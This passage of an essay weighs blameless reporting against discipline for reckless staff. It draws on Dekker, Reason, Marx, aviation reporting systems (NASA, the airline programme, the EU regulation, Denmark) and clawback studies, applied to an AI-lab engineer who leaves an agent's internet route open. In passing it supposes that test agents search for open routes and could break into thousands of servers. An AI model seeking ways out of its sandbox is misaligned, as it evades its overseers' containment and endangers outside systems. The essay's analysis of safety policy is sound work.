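This is a good argument against letting the engineer's manager decide her case alone, but a less persuasive one against drawing any line at all. Dekker accepts that people can make such judgements, and the fact that an act can be described in several ways doesn't make every description equally accurate. A panel that knew the facts would have little trouble telling an engineer who mistyped a setting from one who disabled a safeguard she knew was necessary. The hard cases are those in which the panel can't establish what the engineer knew.

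### Staff who knowingly cut corners

People who knowingly ignore a safety rule are the hardest case for this view. In 2009, Wachter and another patient-safety expert, Peter Pronovost, proposed penalties for staff who repeatedly failed to wash their hands or follow other established practices. Most of the penalties were suspensions of the right to treat patients, according to PSNet's summary of their paper, *Balancing "no blame" with accountability in patient safety*. Wachter pointed out that staff washed their hands only about half the time they should, and he didn't believe the system fully explained this. A lab without penalties could have the same problem with an engineer who skips the network check every week.

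Dekker told Wachter that he would consider punishment only after a hospital had ruled out every reasonable systemic explanation, such as workload or the design of its washing facilities. Otherwise managers could blame staff and leave those problems unfixed. Wachter replied that staff could then use any imperfection as an excuse. He has a point, since every workplace has imperfections and a manager who must first remove them all may never act.

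Dekker's broader answer is that people can be held accountable without blame, by explaining a lapse and helping to put it right. The engineer could write up why she skipped the check, search other tests for open routes and help build a tool that closes them automatically. This might take her longer than the hour she saved, and she would have to explain herself to colleagues whose opinion she values. Unlike a fine, it would also leave the lab with a repair.

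Someone who cares little about colleagues' opinions may not mind any of this much. A lab could still withdraw her permission to run agent tests without cutting her pay, much as Mersey Care kept suspension for people who posed a threat. She might see that as punishment, but it would directly protect others, and the lab could restore her permission once she had shown that she would follow the rules.

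### Harm to people outside the lab

Explaining what happened and repairing the harm are easiest when the people involved can meet. Dekker describes parents who lost a baby in a forceps delivery and asked how the hospital was looking after the obstetrician. If an AI agent broke into thousands of servers, the lab might not know who all the owners were, and the engineer couldn't repay their losses, so the obligation would fall mainly on the lab. A court could make the lab compensate the owners without the lab taking anything from the engineer. The restorative approach can therefore provide for victims even when the engineer can't repay them.

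It is less clear that the approach would do enough to prevent the harm. An early report is more valuable when a lapse could do more damage, which strengthens the case for protecting people who report. But a report helps only if there is time to act on it. Google took two days to restore its erased servers, and very few users noticed. An agent with an open connection might do lasting harm before the engineer returns in the morning. If every lapse carried that risk, the lab would need fewer lapses in total. In the invented example above, the 90 lapses under pay penalties would then be better than the 100 without them, even though more stayed hidden.

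Supporters of blameless reporting can answer that an automatic check would prevent more of these lapses than fear of a penalty would, and that the lab learns which checks to build from reports of near misses. This is convincing for forgotten settings and faulty templates, but much less so for an engineer who can switch the check off and knows she would face no penalty beyond an awkward meeting.

Hospitals have a further safeguard, because professional boards can revoke a doctor's licence even if the employer imposes no penalty. AI engineers have no such licence. If a lab gave up penalties, outsiders would have to rely on it to remove a reckless engineer from dangerous work, and might never learn whether it did. Dekker acknowledges that rules protecting people who report can also keep information from patients and families who have good reason to want it.

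## The case for a line between honest error and recklessness

The psychologist James Reason accepted most of the argument against blame but did not think employers should give up punishment. In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, Reason (1997) judged from experience that perhaps 90% or more of unsafe acts deserve no blame. He thought an amnesty for the rest would lose the workforce's respect, because front-line workers usually know who habitually bends the rules. Under his version of just culture, an organisation may even reward people for reporting hazards, but it also makes clear which conduct it won't accept.

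The line matters for reporting because an employee who can't tell how her employer will treat a lapse has to allow for the worst. Reason quotes David Marx, an aircraft engineer who later took a law degree, complaining that with the many amnesty schemes airlines had introduced, an employee needed to be a lawyer to work out whether it was safe to come forward. If everyone at an AI lab understands the same line, an engineer who mistyped a setting knows before she reports the mistake that it falls on the safe side.

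### Console, coach or discipline

Marx became the best-known advocate of this approach in American hospitals. In PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), he divides unsafe conduct into three categories. ECRI's *The Differences Between Human Error, At-Risk Behavior, and Reckless Behavior Are Key* describes how a manager should respond to each.

- **Human error** is inadvertent, such as a slip, a forgotten step or a mistake made from wrong information. The manager consoles the person and the organisation redesigns the task. Discipline is pointless because nobody chose the error.
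- **At-risk behaviour** is a shortcut whose danger the person does not see or wrongly believes to be justified. A pharmacist might scan one container several times instead of scanning each container in a batch. The manager coaches her, which means discussing the danger, finding out why the shortcut is attractive and removing the reasons for it.
- **Recklessness** is conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The manager disciplines the person, whether or not any harm followed.

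Recklessness means disregarding a danger. Knowingly breaking a rule is not enough, though many employers treat the two as the same. *Patient Safety and the “Just Culture”* (Marx, 2001) cites an American airline that found a knowing breach of company policy in more than half of its maintenance mishaps. Most of these breaches had become normal practice without staff realising how much danger they added. If an employer punished them all, staff would soon claim to have followed the procedure even when they had not.

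Marx gives the example of a hospital worker who took a blood sample from a patient annoyed by the bright lights. The rules required her to label the tubes at the bedside, but she turned the lights off and did the labelling at the nurses' station. There she picked up someone else's tube by mistake, and the patient later had a bad reaction to a transfusion. Marx asks whether she would have told the same story if she had known the hospital might punish a deliberate breach. She could have said she had no idea how the mix-up happened.

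Negligence is harder to place, because a negligent person should have seen a risk but didn't. Marx found that most companies allowed discipline for negligence, while many of those trying to learn from mistakes had raised the threshold to recklessness. He quotes legal arguments both that the threat of punishment can't influence people who don't realise it applies to them and that it gives people a reason to stop and think before they act. Marx favours the higher threshold and points to large falls in accidents in aviation and industry, but he gives no figures and doesn't separate the effect of lenient discipline from the effects of other safety measures.

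### Reason's questions

Reason offers a sequence of questions for judging an unsafe act. If several people contributed to an accident, investigators should go through the questions separately for each act.

1. **Did the person intend both the action and its consequences?** If so, the act is sabotage or something similar, and probably a matter for the courts.
2. **Had the person taken an unauthorised substance?** This usually means serious blame, but less if there was a medical reason. In 1975 a co-pilot misheard an altitude on the way into Nairobi, and his Boeing 747 came within little more than 200 feet of the ground. He had been treating himself for a tapeworm with drugs that caused drowsiness.
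3. **Did the person knowingly break a safety procedure?** If the procedure was available, workable, intelligible and correct, the act may be reckless. If it wasn't, the organisation induced the violation.
4. **Would a comparable colleague have done the same?** If so, the error is probably blameless. If not, investigators ask whether poor training, poor selection or inexperience explains it, and consider negligence only if none of them does.
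5. **Does the person have a history of unsafe acts?** A history doesn't necessarily add to the blame for this act, but it may call for training or a different job.

The fourth question is the substitution test, which Reason takes from Neil Johnston. Investigators ask whether someone with similar qualifications and experience would have acted differently in the same position, seeing events as they unfolded. Reason also suggests asking a "jury" of the person's peers whether they could be sure of not making the same kind of error.

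Failing the test does not prove fault. A technician's faulty wiring of a signal box contributed to the Clapham Junction rail disaster. A properly trained technician would have done the job differently, but this one was largely self-taught and poorly supervised, so Reason places most of the responsibility on the railway.

Reason draws a firm line only around malicious damage and the dangerous use of drink or drugs. He leaves possible recklessness and possible negligence in a grey area that needs careful judgement. Most of the lapses an AI lab might want to penalise would fall in that grey area.

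### Four versions of the open connection

**A slip.** The engineer is about to close the internet route when a colleague asks her a question. She returns to her screen believing she has already closed it. She didn't intend to leave it open, she wasn't breaking any rule, and few colleagues could be sure they would never do the same. Reason and Marx would both clear her. Reason would blame her more if she had slipped while knowingly breaking another rule, such as one against running tests alone at night, because breaking rules makes errors more likely and more dangerous.

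Suppose an engineer skips the network check, as everyone on her team does. If the tool for it crashes half the time, Reason's third question suggests the lab is at fault. If the tool works well and the team merely finds it tedious, she has knowingly broken a workable procedure, which is possible recklessness on Reason's scheme unless the shortcut has become automatic. Marx would ask whether she saw the danger, and would recommend coaching if months of uneventful tests had persuaded her that there was none.

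The substitution test also favours her, since her colleagues did the same, but that reasoning would clear every member of a careless team. *Practicing Just Culture in Biomedical Laboratories* (Vijayan, 2025) includes a biomedical laboratory worker's account of a similar case. Senior staff had taught newcomers to fill centrifuge tubes by eye instead of weighing them to balance the machine. When the centrifuge exploded, people accused whoever had used it last, although nobody had been balancing the tubes. Punishing that person for bad luck would not have changed what newcomers were taught.

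The security team warns the engineer that agents in recent tests have been searching for open routes, and she replies that she understands. That evening she skips the check because her results are due in the morning. This is the clearest case for discipline, since the procedure worked, most colleagues with the same warning would have followed it, and her reply shows that she knew the danger.

The case for calling her reckless would be weaker if the warning had been only a reminder to follow the checklist, since that would show only that she knew the rule. The lab might still discipline her if she had ignored repeated coaching, and New Zealand's aviation regulator allows either remedial or punitive action for repeated at-risk behaviour. The deadline also complicates the case, because ECRI says reckless people usually put their own needs first, and this engineer was partly trying to deliver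 the lab's results on time. If her manager told her to finish the test whatever it took, the panel should judge his instruction separately, and it may be worse than what she did.

Suppose the engineer makes the same innocent slip, but finds the open route in the morning, closes it and tells nobody. She is still not to blame for the slip, but hiding it is a separate, deliberate act. If the lab clearly requires staff to report open routes, she has knowingly broken that rule. Her silence also means that colleagues who may be using the same faulty template get no warning.

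If she also alters the logs, her conduct resembles another of Marx's cases. A blood-bank technologist skipped a second check to avoid speaking to a supervisor she disliked, and forged an absent colleague's initials. The patient received the right blood, but Marx still classes the technologist's conduct as reckless. Silence alone is harder to judge, because the lab has to show that the engineer noticed the open route. Under the substitution test, if her colleagues admit that they would have kept quiet too because the last person to report a lapse lost a bonus, much of the fault lies with the lab.

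### When nobody knows what careful work looks like

These judgements assume that someone can say what a careful engineer would have done. That assumption is reasonable in aviation, where airlines worldwide train pilots to similar standards. A lab may have only four people who have tested a particular kind of agent, each with a different method, and the newest model may do things that its predecessor couldn't. Dobbe wrote in 2022 that the criteria for identifying AI safety risks in complex social settings were still unclear and contested. If experts disagree about whether an open route is a substantial risk, a panel can hardly find that the engineer consciously disregarded one.

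Reason's questions then tend to produce lenient judgments, because almost everyone in a new field is self-taught, like the technician at Clapham Junction. A lab can narrow the gap by writing its own standard. Marx told PSNet that a hospital could declare it reckless to skip the "time out", a pause in which surgical staff confirm the patient and the operation. But the hospital would have to act against anyone who skipped it, or staff would soon go back to treating it as optional. A lab could make the same rule for the network check, at least until its agents change enough to make the check obsolete.

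### How outcomes affect judgements of fault

Even with a clear standard, people may judge the engineer by what her agent did overnight. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey gave people descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, including everything relevant that the decision-maker had known, and varied the result. People rated the same thinking as better, and the decision-maker as more competent, when things turned out well. They did so even though those who were asked said that outcomes shouldn't affect their ratings.

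Some employers have made this bias a policy. Marx describes a Texas hospital that gave nurses points for medication errors. On his figures, the type of error, the drug and how the nurse gave it could add up to between 4 and 17 points. The hospital then added 5 points if the patient was unharmed and 70 if the patient died, and a nurse with more than 55 points could be dismissed. A nurse could therefore lose her job over the most trivial error if the patient died, while the worst error scored 22 points and led to a written warning if the patient was unharmed.

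Status can also distort judgement. Marx told PSNet that hospital staff viewed the same failure to wash hands very differently depending on whether a doctor or a nurse was responsible. A lab might likewise be quicker to see recklessness in a recent hire than in a researcher it would struggle to replace.

### How often assessors agree

ECRI reports from its work with healthcare organisations that leaders may define these categories correctly while their disciplinary policies still confuse at-risk behaviour with recklessness. This is an observation from practice, not a measurement of how often assessors agree.

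Trained professionals often disagree on a related question, whether harm was preventable. In *Methods for evaluating adverse drug event preventability in emergency department patients*, clinicians used three guides to judge whether harm from medicines had been preventable. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, on which 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa between clinicians using the same guide was 0.53 to 0.55. It fell to between 0.30 and 0.40 when they had to separate definitely preventable harm from probably preventable harm.

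The three guides gave nearly identical results, with kappas of 0.88 or more. This suggests that most of the disagreement came from the assessors, and that a lab wouldn't gain much by perfecting the wording of its questions. Using several assessors for each case would probably help more. However, preventability is not the same as fault, and working out what an engineer was thinking is probably harder than judging preventability.

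Research in aircraft maintenance points to another source of inconsistency. *Just Culture’s shifting “line in the sand”*, by Cromie, describes a junior technician who used an unapproved tool and caused $200,000 of damage. The company had only one correct tool, he would have had to wait an hour for it, and he had often seen senior colleagues use the unapproved one. Cromie found that staff at one company reasoned in line with just culture but started from different levels of discipline depending on their site, region, role and experience. His slides put operational staff towards the punitive end and managers towards the lenient end, so a jury of peers may not be more lenient than managers.

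### Whether any line is arbitrary

These findings give some support to Dekker's objection that people construct fault when they describe an event. Dekker and Nyce (2013) also question whether a formula for judging intention can deliver justice. Supporters of a line can still make it much fairer, even if they concede that its exact position is partly a matter of convention.

An employer can publish in advance where it draws the line between honest error and recklessness. NHS Improvement, an English health service body, issued a guide based on Reason's work, with questions for managers about the employee's health, whether a peer would have acted the same way, and any mitigating circumstances. Staff can read such a guide before anything goes wrong, and the employer will find it harder to invent a new standard after an embarrassing incident.

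The panel judging the case can also work without knowing the outcome. A lab could give the panel the test settings, the warning and the messages about the deadline, but withhold the record of what the agent did. Everyone at a small lab will have heard about a serious break-in, so the panel might need members from outside. The lab would also need to send the panel harmless cases, because if it sees only disasters, it will guess what happened.

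An employer can set the line far from ordinary error. The English judge Lord Denning did the opposite in 1978 by ruling that in some highly skilled jobs a single failure could justify dismissal. James Reason replied that everyone makes errors, so an employer that applied this rule consistently would eventually have to dismiss every pilot.

Penalties should be reserved for conduct far from ordinary error, especially because blameless lapses are so common. Suppose staff report 100 lapses, of which 90 are blameless and 10 reckless, and a panel judges each kind correctly 90% of the time. On average, it would penalise nine reckless people and nine innocent ones. If the panel demanded much stronger evidence, it might wrongly condemn only 1% of the innocent but catch only half of the reckless. It would penalise, on average, five reckless people and about one innocent person. The other five reckless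 people would escape a penalty, although the lab could still coach them or stop them running agent tests.

The case for this line leaves open whether the penalty should be a loss of pay. Reason leaves sanctions to each organisation, but warns that delayed punishment generally fails to improve behaviour and causes resentment. A cut to an annual bonus may come many months after the lapse. He supports punishing the few mainly because it shows everyone where the boundary lies and, in the case of dismissal, protects colleagues from a dangerous person. A confidential deduction from an engineer's pay would neither show others the boundary nor protect them from that person.

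A clear line also gives the least reassurance to some of the people the lab most needs to hear from. An engineer who made a slip can read the published rules and feel fairly safe, but one who skipped a check, as her team usually does, can't be so confident. Employers often mistake this kind of at-risk behaviour for recklessness. Yet her report could reveal that the whole team has stopped running the check, and ECRI considers such shortcuts the greatest safety problem an organisation faces.

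## How aviation protects people who report their own mistakes

A line between honest error and recklessness protects an employee only if everyone who could punish her agrees to respect it. When a pilot makes a mistake, her regulator can fine her or suspend her licence, and her airline can discipline or dismiss her. Aviation has three well-documented systems that encourage her to report the mistake anyway. All three restrain the regulator or the state, but only two also restrain the airline, which pays her.

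### Reporting to NASA

In December 1974 an airliner crashed on its approach to Washington, killing 92 people. The crash led to the first American reporting system, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by a director at Denmark's aviation regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, started a voluntary programme in April 1975. It soon decided that NASA should receive the reports instead, so that people would be anonymous to the FAA and more of them would come forward. NASA cannot suspend a pilot's licence, so pilots risk less by reporting their mistakes to it.

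The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current procedure for NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System.

1. The pilot, or anyone else who uses the airspace, sends NASA an account of what happened. The form includes a strip with her name and contact details.
2. NASA checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If it does, NASA forwards it to the authorities with the name still attached.
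3. For any other report, NASA can use the strip to contact her with questions. It then stamps the strip with the date and returns it to her as a receipt, without keeping a copy.
4. NASA deletes everything that might identify her or anyone she mentions. It passes urgent hazards to the FAA once it has removed these details, and publishes periodic findings from the reports.

NASA bars the analysts and managers of the Aviation Safety Reporting System from holding ongoing jobs with the FAA or an airline. The FAA says nobody has breached the system's confidentiality while NASA has run it.

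A report gives the pilot two kinds of protection. The FAA promises not to ask NASA for it or use it as evidence against her, except where it concerns a crime or an accident. But the FAA may learn of her mistake in another way, for example from a controller who saw her descend below her assigned altitude. In that case she can show her receipt and claim a waiver, provided that she meets four conditions:

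- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that she lacked the competence or qualifications to fly.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- She can prove that she sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when she knew or should have known about it.

Under the waiver, the FAA will not fine her or suspend her licence, but it may still formally find that she broke the rules. Since the waiver requires five years without such a finding, using it once would seem to rule out using it again for the next five years.

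The waiver is more generous than the discount that Kaplow and Shavell recommend, which shrinks as investigators gather evidence. A pilot who has already heard from the controller can still file a report and keep the whole benefit. The FAA gives up some deterrence, but only for inadvertent violations, which fines are least likely to prevent. The waiver also gives pilots a selfish reason to report. *NASA's potentially complicating caveat*, published by AOPA, an American pilots' association, and written by a lawyer who advises its members, describes the waiver as a significant benefit that can keep pilots flying.

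Because the waiver excludes accidents, its protection depends partly on luck. A pilot who crosses a runway by mistake can claim the waiver if the runway is empty but not if she hits another aircraft. The exclusion has some logic, because investigators will examine an accident, unlike a near miss, whether or not anyone confesses.

NASA (2021) describes the system as non-punitive, but the promise not to punish binds only the FAA. A pilot's only protection from her employer is that NASA won't reveal her name. If the airline learns of her mistake from its own records, nothing in the system prevents it from disciplining her.

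### Reporting through the airline

The Aviation Safety Action Program partly fills this gap. An airline, the FAA and usually a union sign an agreement that lets a group of staff, such as pilots or mechanics, report safety problems to their own company. The FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* counts 262 operators with 767 programmes between them.

Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), each report goes to a programme manager, who can remove the reporter's name before sending the report to a review committee. The committee has one representative each from the company, the employees and the FAA. It may interview the reporter, and it decides by consensus whether to accept the report. Consensus means that every member finds the decision acceptable, even if it is nobody's first choice. If the members can't agree about an apparent violation, the FAA's representative decides.

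Once the committee accepts a report, the FAA takes no action against the person who made it. The committee may ask her to do some training or talk to a mentor, and she loses the protection if she refuses. The airline should keep the training or mentoring out of her personnel file. The committee can also recommend changes to the airline's procedures. The airline may decline, but the programme's database must record why.

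The committee must exclude several kinds of conduct:

- **Recklessness**, which the FAA defines as gross disregard for safety or deliberate indifference to it.
- **Intentional violations**, in which the person knew that a rule prohibited what she did. There is a narrow exception for emergencies in flight.
- **The "Big Five"**, which are criminal activity, substance abuse, controlled substances, alcohol and intentional falsification.
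- **Conduct outside the person's job.**

A reporting programme may also exclude someone who repeats a violation that it has already tried to correct. In his foreword to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), James Reason notes that the experience of aviation organisations that make such distinctions seems to support his estimate that few unsafe acts deserve blame.

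The programme excludes intentional violations, even when someone knowingly takes a shortcut that she believes is safe. This makes it stricter than David Marx's approach to at-risk behaviour. For example, the programme would not cover an engineer who skipped a compulsory network check because her whole team did so.

However, she keeps some protection even if her report is excluded. Unless the report involves the Big Five, the FAA's representative may pass on only basic facts such as the date, the flight number and the apparent violation, and the FAA then has to do its own investigation. The airline may not use the report, or anything she told the committee, to discipline her, even if the committee rejected her report as reckless. Only a Big Five report can be used as evidence for company discipline.

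### When nobody else knows

The programme is especially lenient towards sole-source reports, the FAA's term for reports of events that nobody would otherwise have discovered. Earlier versions set strict deadlines. Lateness no longer counts against a sole-source report, though it can still be a problem if there is other evidence of the event. A mechanic who realises in March that he fitted the wrong part in January can still come forward, as long as his mistake was not one of the excluded kinds.

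This fits the economic argument for penalizing people least when they report mistakes the authorities would not otherwise discover. The opposite rule would give a mechanic who had missed the deadline a strong reason to stay silent while the aircraft kept flying.

How far the airline can discipline a pilot also depends on whether it has evidence independent of her report. If a controller tells the airline that she flew at the wrong altitude, the airline may act on that, even if the committee accepts her report and the FAA does nothing. If her report is the only source, the airline has no evidence it may use. Evidence the airline found only because of what she reported doesn't count as independent.

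Two pilots often share a mistake, and one may report it without telling the other. The committee can then invite the second pilot to submit a report, which it treats the same way as the first. The FAA may investigate a second pilot who doesn't reply in time. The invitation makes it easier for the first pilot to be candid, since they can describe the other's part in the mistake without necessarily exposing them to punishment.

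### The European rule

In Europe, *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), which has applied since November 2015, restrains employers directly. It requires pilots, controllers, mechanics and some other staff to report specified events within 72 hours of learning of them, and employers must provide a voluntary channel for reporting everything else. It also adds a detail to the usual definition of a just culture by protecting staff whose conduct is "commensurate with their experience and training", which means an organisation should expect less of a newcomer than of a veteran.

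The regulation bars employers from subjecting staff to "any prejudice" on the basis of what a reporter has disclosed. This protects the reporter and anyone else the report mentions. The regulation does not list examples of prejudice or mention pay, but the phrase is broad enough to include a smaller bonus as well as dismissal.

The protection has two exceptions. The first is wilful misconduct. The second is a manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk, together with a profound failure of professional responsibility that causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. An ordinary careless mistake would not meet this test. The regulation replaced the 2003 directive, whose exception for gross negligence Sidney Dekker criticised, and it describes the excluded conduct much more fully. But someone still has to decide whether a risk was obvious, and the regulation does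 not define "wilful misconduct". Britain has kept the same exceptions in *Protection of the information source*, its own version of the relevant article.

Several other provisions help make the promise believable. Designated staff must handle reports independently and may share names with colleagues only when absolutely necessary to investigate an event for safety purposes. Each employer must consult staff representatives and then adopt internal rules on just culture. The European Union Agency for Railways (2022) publishes a declaration recommending that these rules specify how the organisation will identify unacceptable behaviour and who will take part in the decision. An employee who thinks her employer has broken the rules can complain to a national body, and the employer may not penalise her for it. Each country must also set penalties for breaches.

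According to the European regulation's preamble, someone who was required to report an event and intentionally did not should lose the protection and face penalties if a report of that event mentions them.

### What an employer can still do

| | NASA system | Airline programme | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who handles the report | NASA | A committee from the company, the staff and the FAA | Designated staff, usually at the employer |
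| What the regulator or state promises | No fine or licence suspension, on four conditions | No action on accepted reports | No proceedings over inadvertent breaches known only from a report, subject to national criminal law |
| What the employer promises | Nothing | No discipline based on the report, except for the Big Five | No prejudice based on the report, with two exceptions |
| What the employer can still act on | Anything it learns | Independent evidence | Independent evidence, on the wording of the rule |
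| What the promise rests on | FAA policy and regulations | An agreement that any party can leave | Law |

The employer's promise matters most to an engineer with $2 million in unvested stock. If AI labs had only a copy of the NASA system, as some proposals for AI suggest, she could tell an outside body about the open connection without fear of a fine. But if her manager found the connection in the logs a week later, the lab could cancel her stock, and she would have no receipt that the lab had to honour.

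A lab that copied the airline programme could not cancel her stock because of her report, but it could still do so if an automatic alert had reached the security team first. Cases would be harder to settle if the lab already had the evidence but had never looked at it. For example, the lab's logs may record the open connection in full, and the security team could use her report to find that record. Under the FAA's rule, evidence found this way would not be independent, but she might struggle to prove that her report had led the lab to it.

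Neither promise would mean much if her manager quietly gave her a smaller bonus. Aviation's best safeguard is to limit who finds out. Airlines keep corrective training out of personnel files and European employers restrict access to names, but the manager of a five-person team will probably know anyway.

### What happened in Denmark

Denmark changed its protections twice within a few years, which gives some idea of how much they matter. Danish pilots and airlines had long sent reports to the national regulator, but the law did not protect them from prosecution or keep their reports from journalists who asked for copies. In 1997 freedom-of-information rules forced the regulator to disclose the contents of some reports. Christensen says airlines complained, and that in 1998 the number of reports fell to half its 1996 level.

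The Danish parliament unanimously passed a law on reporting aviation safety events in 2001. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) describes its three main provisions. Staff had to report safety events, the authorities could not disclose the reports, and nobody could be prosecuted on the basis of a report they had submitted. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* adds that breaching a report's confidentiality became an offence.

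Published accounts of the reform often state that air traffic controllers had been making about 15 reports a year and made about 980 in the new system's first year. Denmark's official figures roughly support the second number. The regulator received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002, and about 24% of them, or some 870, came through the new air traffic category. The increase lasted, with the system collecting 20,722 reports by March 2007, an average of about 3,700 a year.

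Immunity was not the only possible cause of this increase. The same law made it illegal not to report, which gave controllers a reason to come forward even if they doubted the promise of protection. Controllers had also filed almost no reports before the reform, so any working system would have produced a huge percentage increase. Flight reports, which the regulator already collected before the reform, rose by just over 75%. That figure is probably a better guide to what a lab with an existing reporting channel could expect, although it also combines the effects of the duty to report, the secrecy and the immunity.

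The fall in reports after 1997 is in some ways better evidence, because Christensen mentions no change in the duty to report then. The main change was that people learned their reports could become public. Dekker and Laursen describe the same pattern more widely, writing that reports increase enormously when systems become confidential, and fall dramatically or almost stop when court proceedings threaten to expose the people who made them. One account they cite for the increase is by Peter Nørbjerg, who headed incident investigation at Denmark's air traffic control company, so their evidence is not independent of the Danish case.

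Denmark's experience doesn't show how pay penalties affect reporting either. People who reported mistakes there feared publicity and prosecution, and the official account describes immunity from prosecution but doesn't mention bonuses or discipline by employers. Someone who stays silent for fear of a newspaper story would probably also stay silent for fear of losing a year's pay, but the Danish figures can't confirm this.

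### When airlines and unions fell out

A dispute between US airlines and their pilots is closer to the question of pay because it concerned what employers could do. In the late 2000s, the pilots' reporting programmes at American Airlines, Delta and Comair lapsed after the companies and the unions failed to agree about discipline. The regulator's promise did not cause the disagreement. Pilots could still report to NASA and qualify for the associated waiver, but they no longer had an agreement that limited discipline by their own airline.

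The lapses show how fragile such an agreement can be. Under the FAA's current rules, any party may still withdraw from a programme at any time for any reason, and the airline keeps its right to discipline staff on independent evidence. A union that believes the airline is interpreting "independent" too broadly can leave, and so can an airline that believes pilots are using reports to escape deserved punishment. If an AI lab could cancel its promise as easily, an engineer would have to consider whether the promise would outlast her stock's four-year vesting period. A lab could ease that worry by guaranteeing that any withdrawal would apply only to safety lapses reported afterwards.

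The lapses in the programmes are weaker evidence of how much discipline reduces reporting. They show that pilots and airlines cared enough about the terms to let the programmes end, but not how many mistakes went unreported as a result.

### What the number of reports can't tell anyone

If reports double, mistakes may have become more common, or people may have become more willing to admit them. Voluntary reports can't distinguish between the two, because they come only from people who choose to report. Christensen also lists bias among the weaknesses of Denmark's system, even though reporting there is compulsory. The regulator can enforce that duty only when it learns of an event from another source.

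Denmark's figures on runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle enters a runway without permission, show why changes in the number of reports are hard to interpret. The regulator noticed many potential cases in the new reports and ran a safety campaign in the autumn of 2002. Reported incursions by private aircraft rose from 23 that year to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 by 2006. The initial rise probably reflects greater awareness, since the campaign presumably didn't make pilots more careless. Christensen treats the later fall as an improvement, but it could also reflect a decline in reporting.

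The reports still helped find the cause. They showed that most of the problem involved leisure flying at a single airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. Reports could similarly show a lab that most of its open connections came from one template, even if the lab didn't know how many there were in total.

Fear of publicity still limits what people in aviation tell one another. At a 2026 Senate hearing on close calls, covered by AVweb, the head of the main American airline association said there were "hundreds" of near misses every day, far more than the public hears about. He was speaking off the cuff and did not define a near miss. The head of an airport executives' association complained that pilots, airlines and controllers sometimes withhold safety information from airports, because airports often have to answer public-records requests and the information could become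 public. Yet the airport is usually the organisation that can repaint a confusing marking or retrain drivers who keep crossing a runway.

His association wants Congress to prohibit airports from releasing safety programme data to anyone except certain operators that hold FAA certificates. That might encourage people to share more, but it would also prevent passengers and nearby residents from learning about hazards at an airport that their taxes may support. As a compromise, Denmark keeps individual reports secret, but its regulator publishes an anonymised summary each year, which since 2004 has also described how the regulator responded.

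## Do penalties and safety bonuses reduce reporting?

Aviation's reporting rules are based on the belief that people hide mistakes when reporting them could hurt them. Denmark's experience supports that belief when the fear is of prosecution or publicity. Research on financial incentives comes mostly from corporate accounting and factories, and much of it relies on counts of reported events.

A pay penalty can lower the number of safety reports a lab receives in three ways. Staff may take more care and have fewer lapses, keep quiet about more of their lapses, or still report them but make them sound harmless. Suppose staff at a lab commit 100 lapses a year and file 40 of them as safety reports. The lab introduces pay penalties, and the next year it receives 30 reports. The table shows three invented explanations for the drop.

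| | Lapses | Filed as safety reports | Filed as routine fixes | Never reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the penalties | 100 | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Staff take more care | 75 | 30 | 0 | 45 |
| Staff keep quiet more often | 100 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Staff use milder descriptions | 100 | 30 | 10 | 60 |

The lab sees 30 safety reports in every case, but people are safer only if the cause is greater care. Research on penalties is therefore useful mainly when it distinguishes between these explanations.

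### Executives who would have to repay their bonuses

The closest experiment to a pay penalty is Pyzoha (2015), *Why do Restatements Decrease in a Clawback Environment?*, which tested whether executives resist correcting their company's published accounts when the correction will cost them money. The trade magazine *CFO* describes the set-up. The 112 participants were chief financial officers, controllers and treasurers of listed companies, and each played the finance chief of an imaginary maker of medical machines. The auditor had concluded that the company used too aggressive an accounting method for its machines the year before, and proposed a restatement. The corrected profit would no longer beat analysts' forecasts, so the finance chief would have to repay all the incentive pay earned for beating them.

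Pyzoha varied how much of the finance chief's pay came from incentives and how good the auditor was. When the auditor was weak, executives with more incentive pay were about 40% less likely to agree to the correction. The difference was smaller when the auditor was stronger.

The experiment suggests that people are less willing to concede an error when doing so would lose them more money. But every participant faced a clawback, so the experiment compares larger losses with smaller ones and cannot show what happens without a clawback. Nobody stood to lose real money. The auditor had also already found the error, and people could honestly disagree about the right accounting method. An engineer who alone knows about an open connection could avoid a penalty more easily, because she wouldn't have to argue with anybody.

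Studies of company records had already found that firms issued fewer restatements after voluntarily adopting clawbacks. The share of the hundred largest American companies with such policies rose from 18% in 2006 to 87% in 2012, according to a survey that CFO cites. Pyzoha accepts that executives probably prepare their accounts more carefully when their bonuses are at risk, but argues that some of the fall in restatements may come from executives who resist corrections after an error is discovered. Restatement counts can't separate these effects because they include an error only once somebody agrees to correct it.

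Other findings give more support to the idea that the accounts really did improve. Researchers have reported that auditors charge lower fees to companies with clawbacks, and that share prices respond more strongly to those companies' announced earnings. If executives were hiding their errors, outsiders would have little reason to trust the accounts more, unless they hadn't noticed the errors were being hidden. However, companies that adopt clawbacks voluntarily may already have been better run.

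### Errors that become "immaterial"

If an American company finds a material error in its past accounts, meaning one important enough to influence investors, it must restate them and file a public notice. If the error is immaterial, the company can quietly revise the old figures in its next report. Clawback policies traditionally applied only to restatements, so executives could keep their bonuses if an error was corrected by revision. Formal restatements have fallen by more than 80% since 2005, according to Virginia Tech's *Andrew Acito Quoted in Wall Street Journal*, while some companies have used quieter corrections even for fairly large errors.

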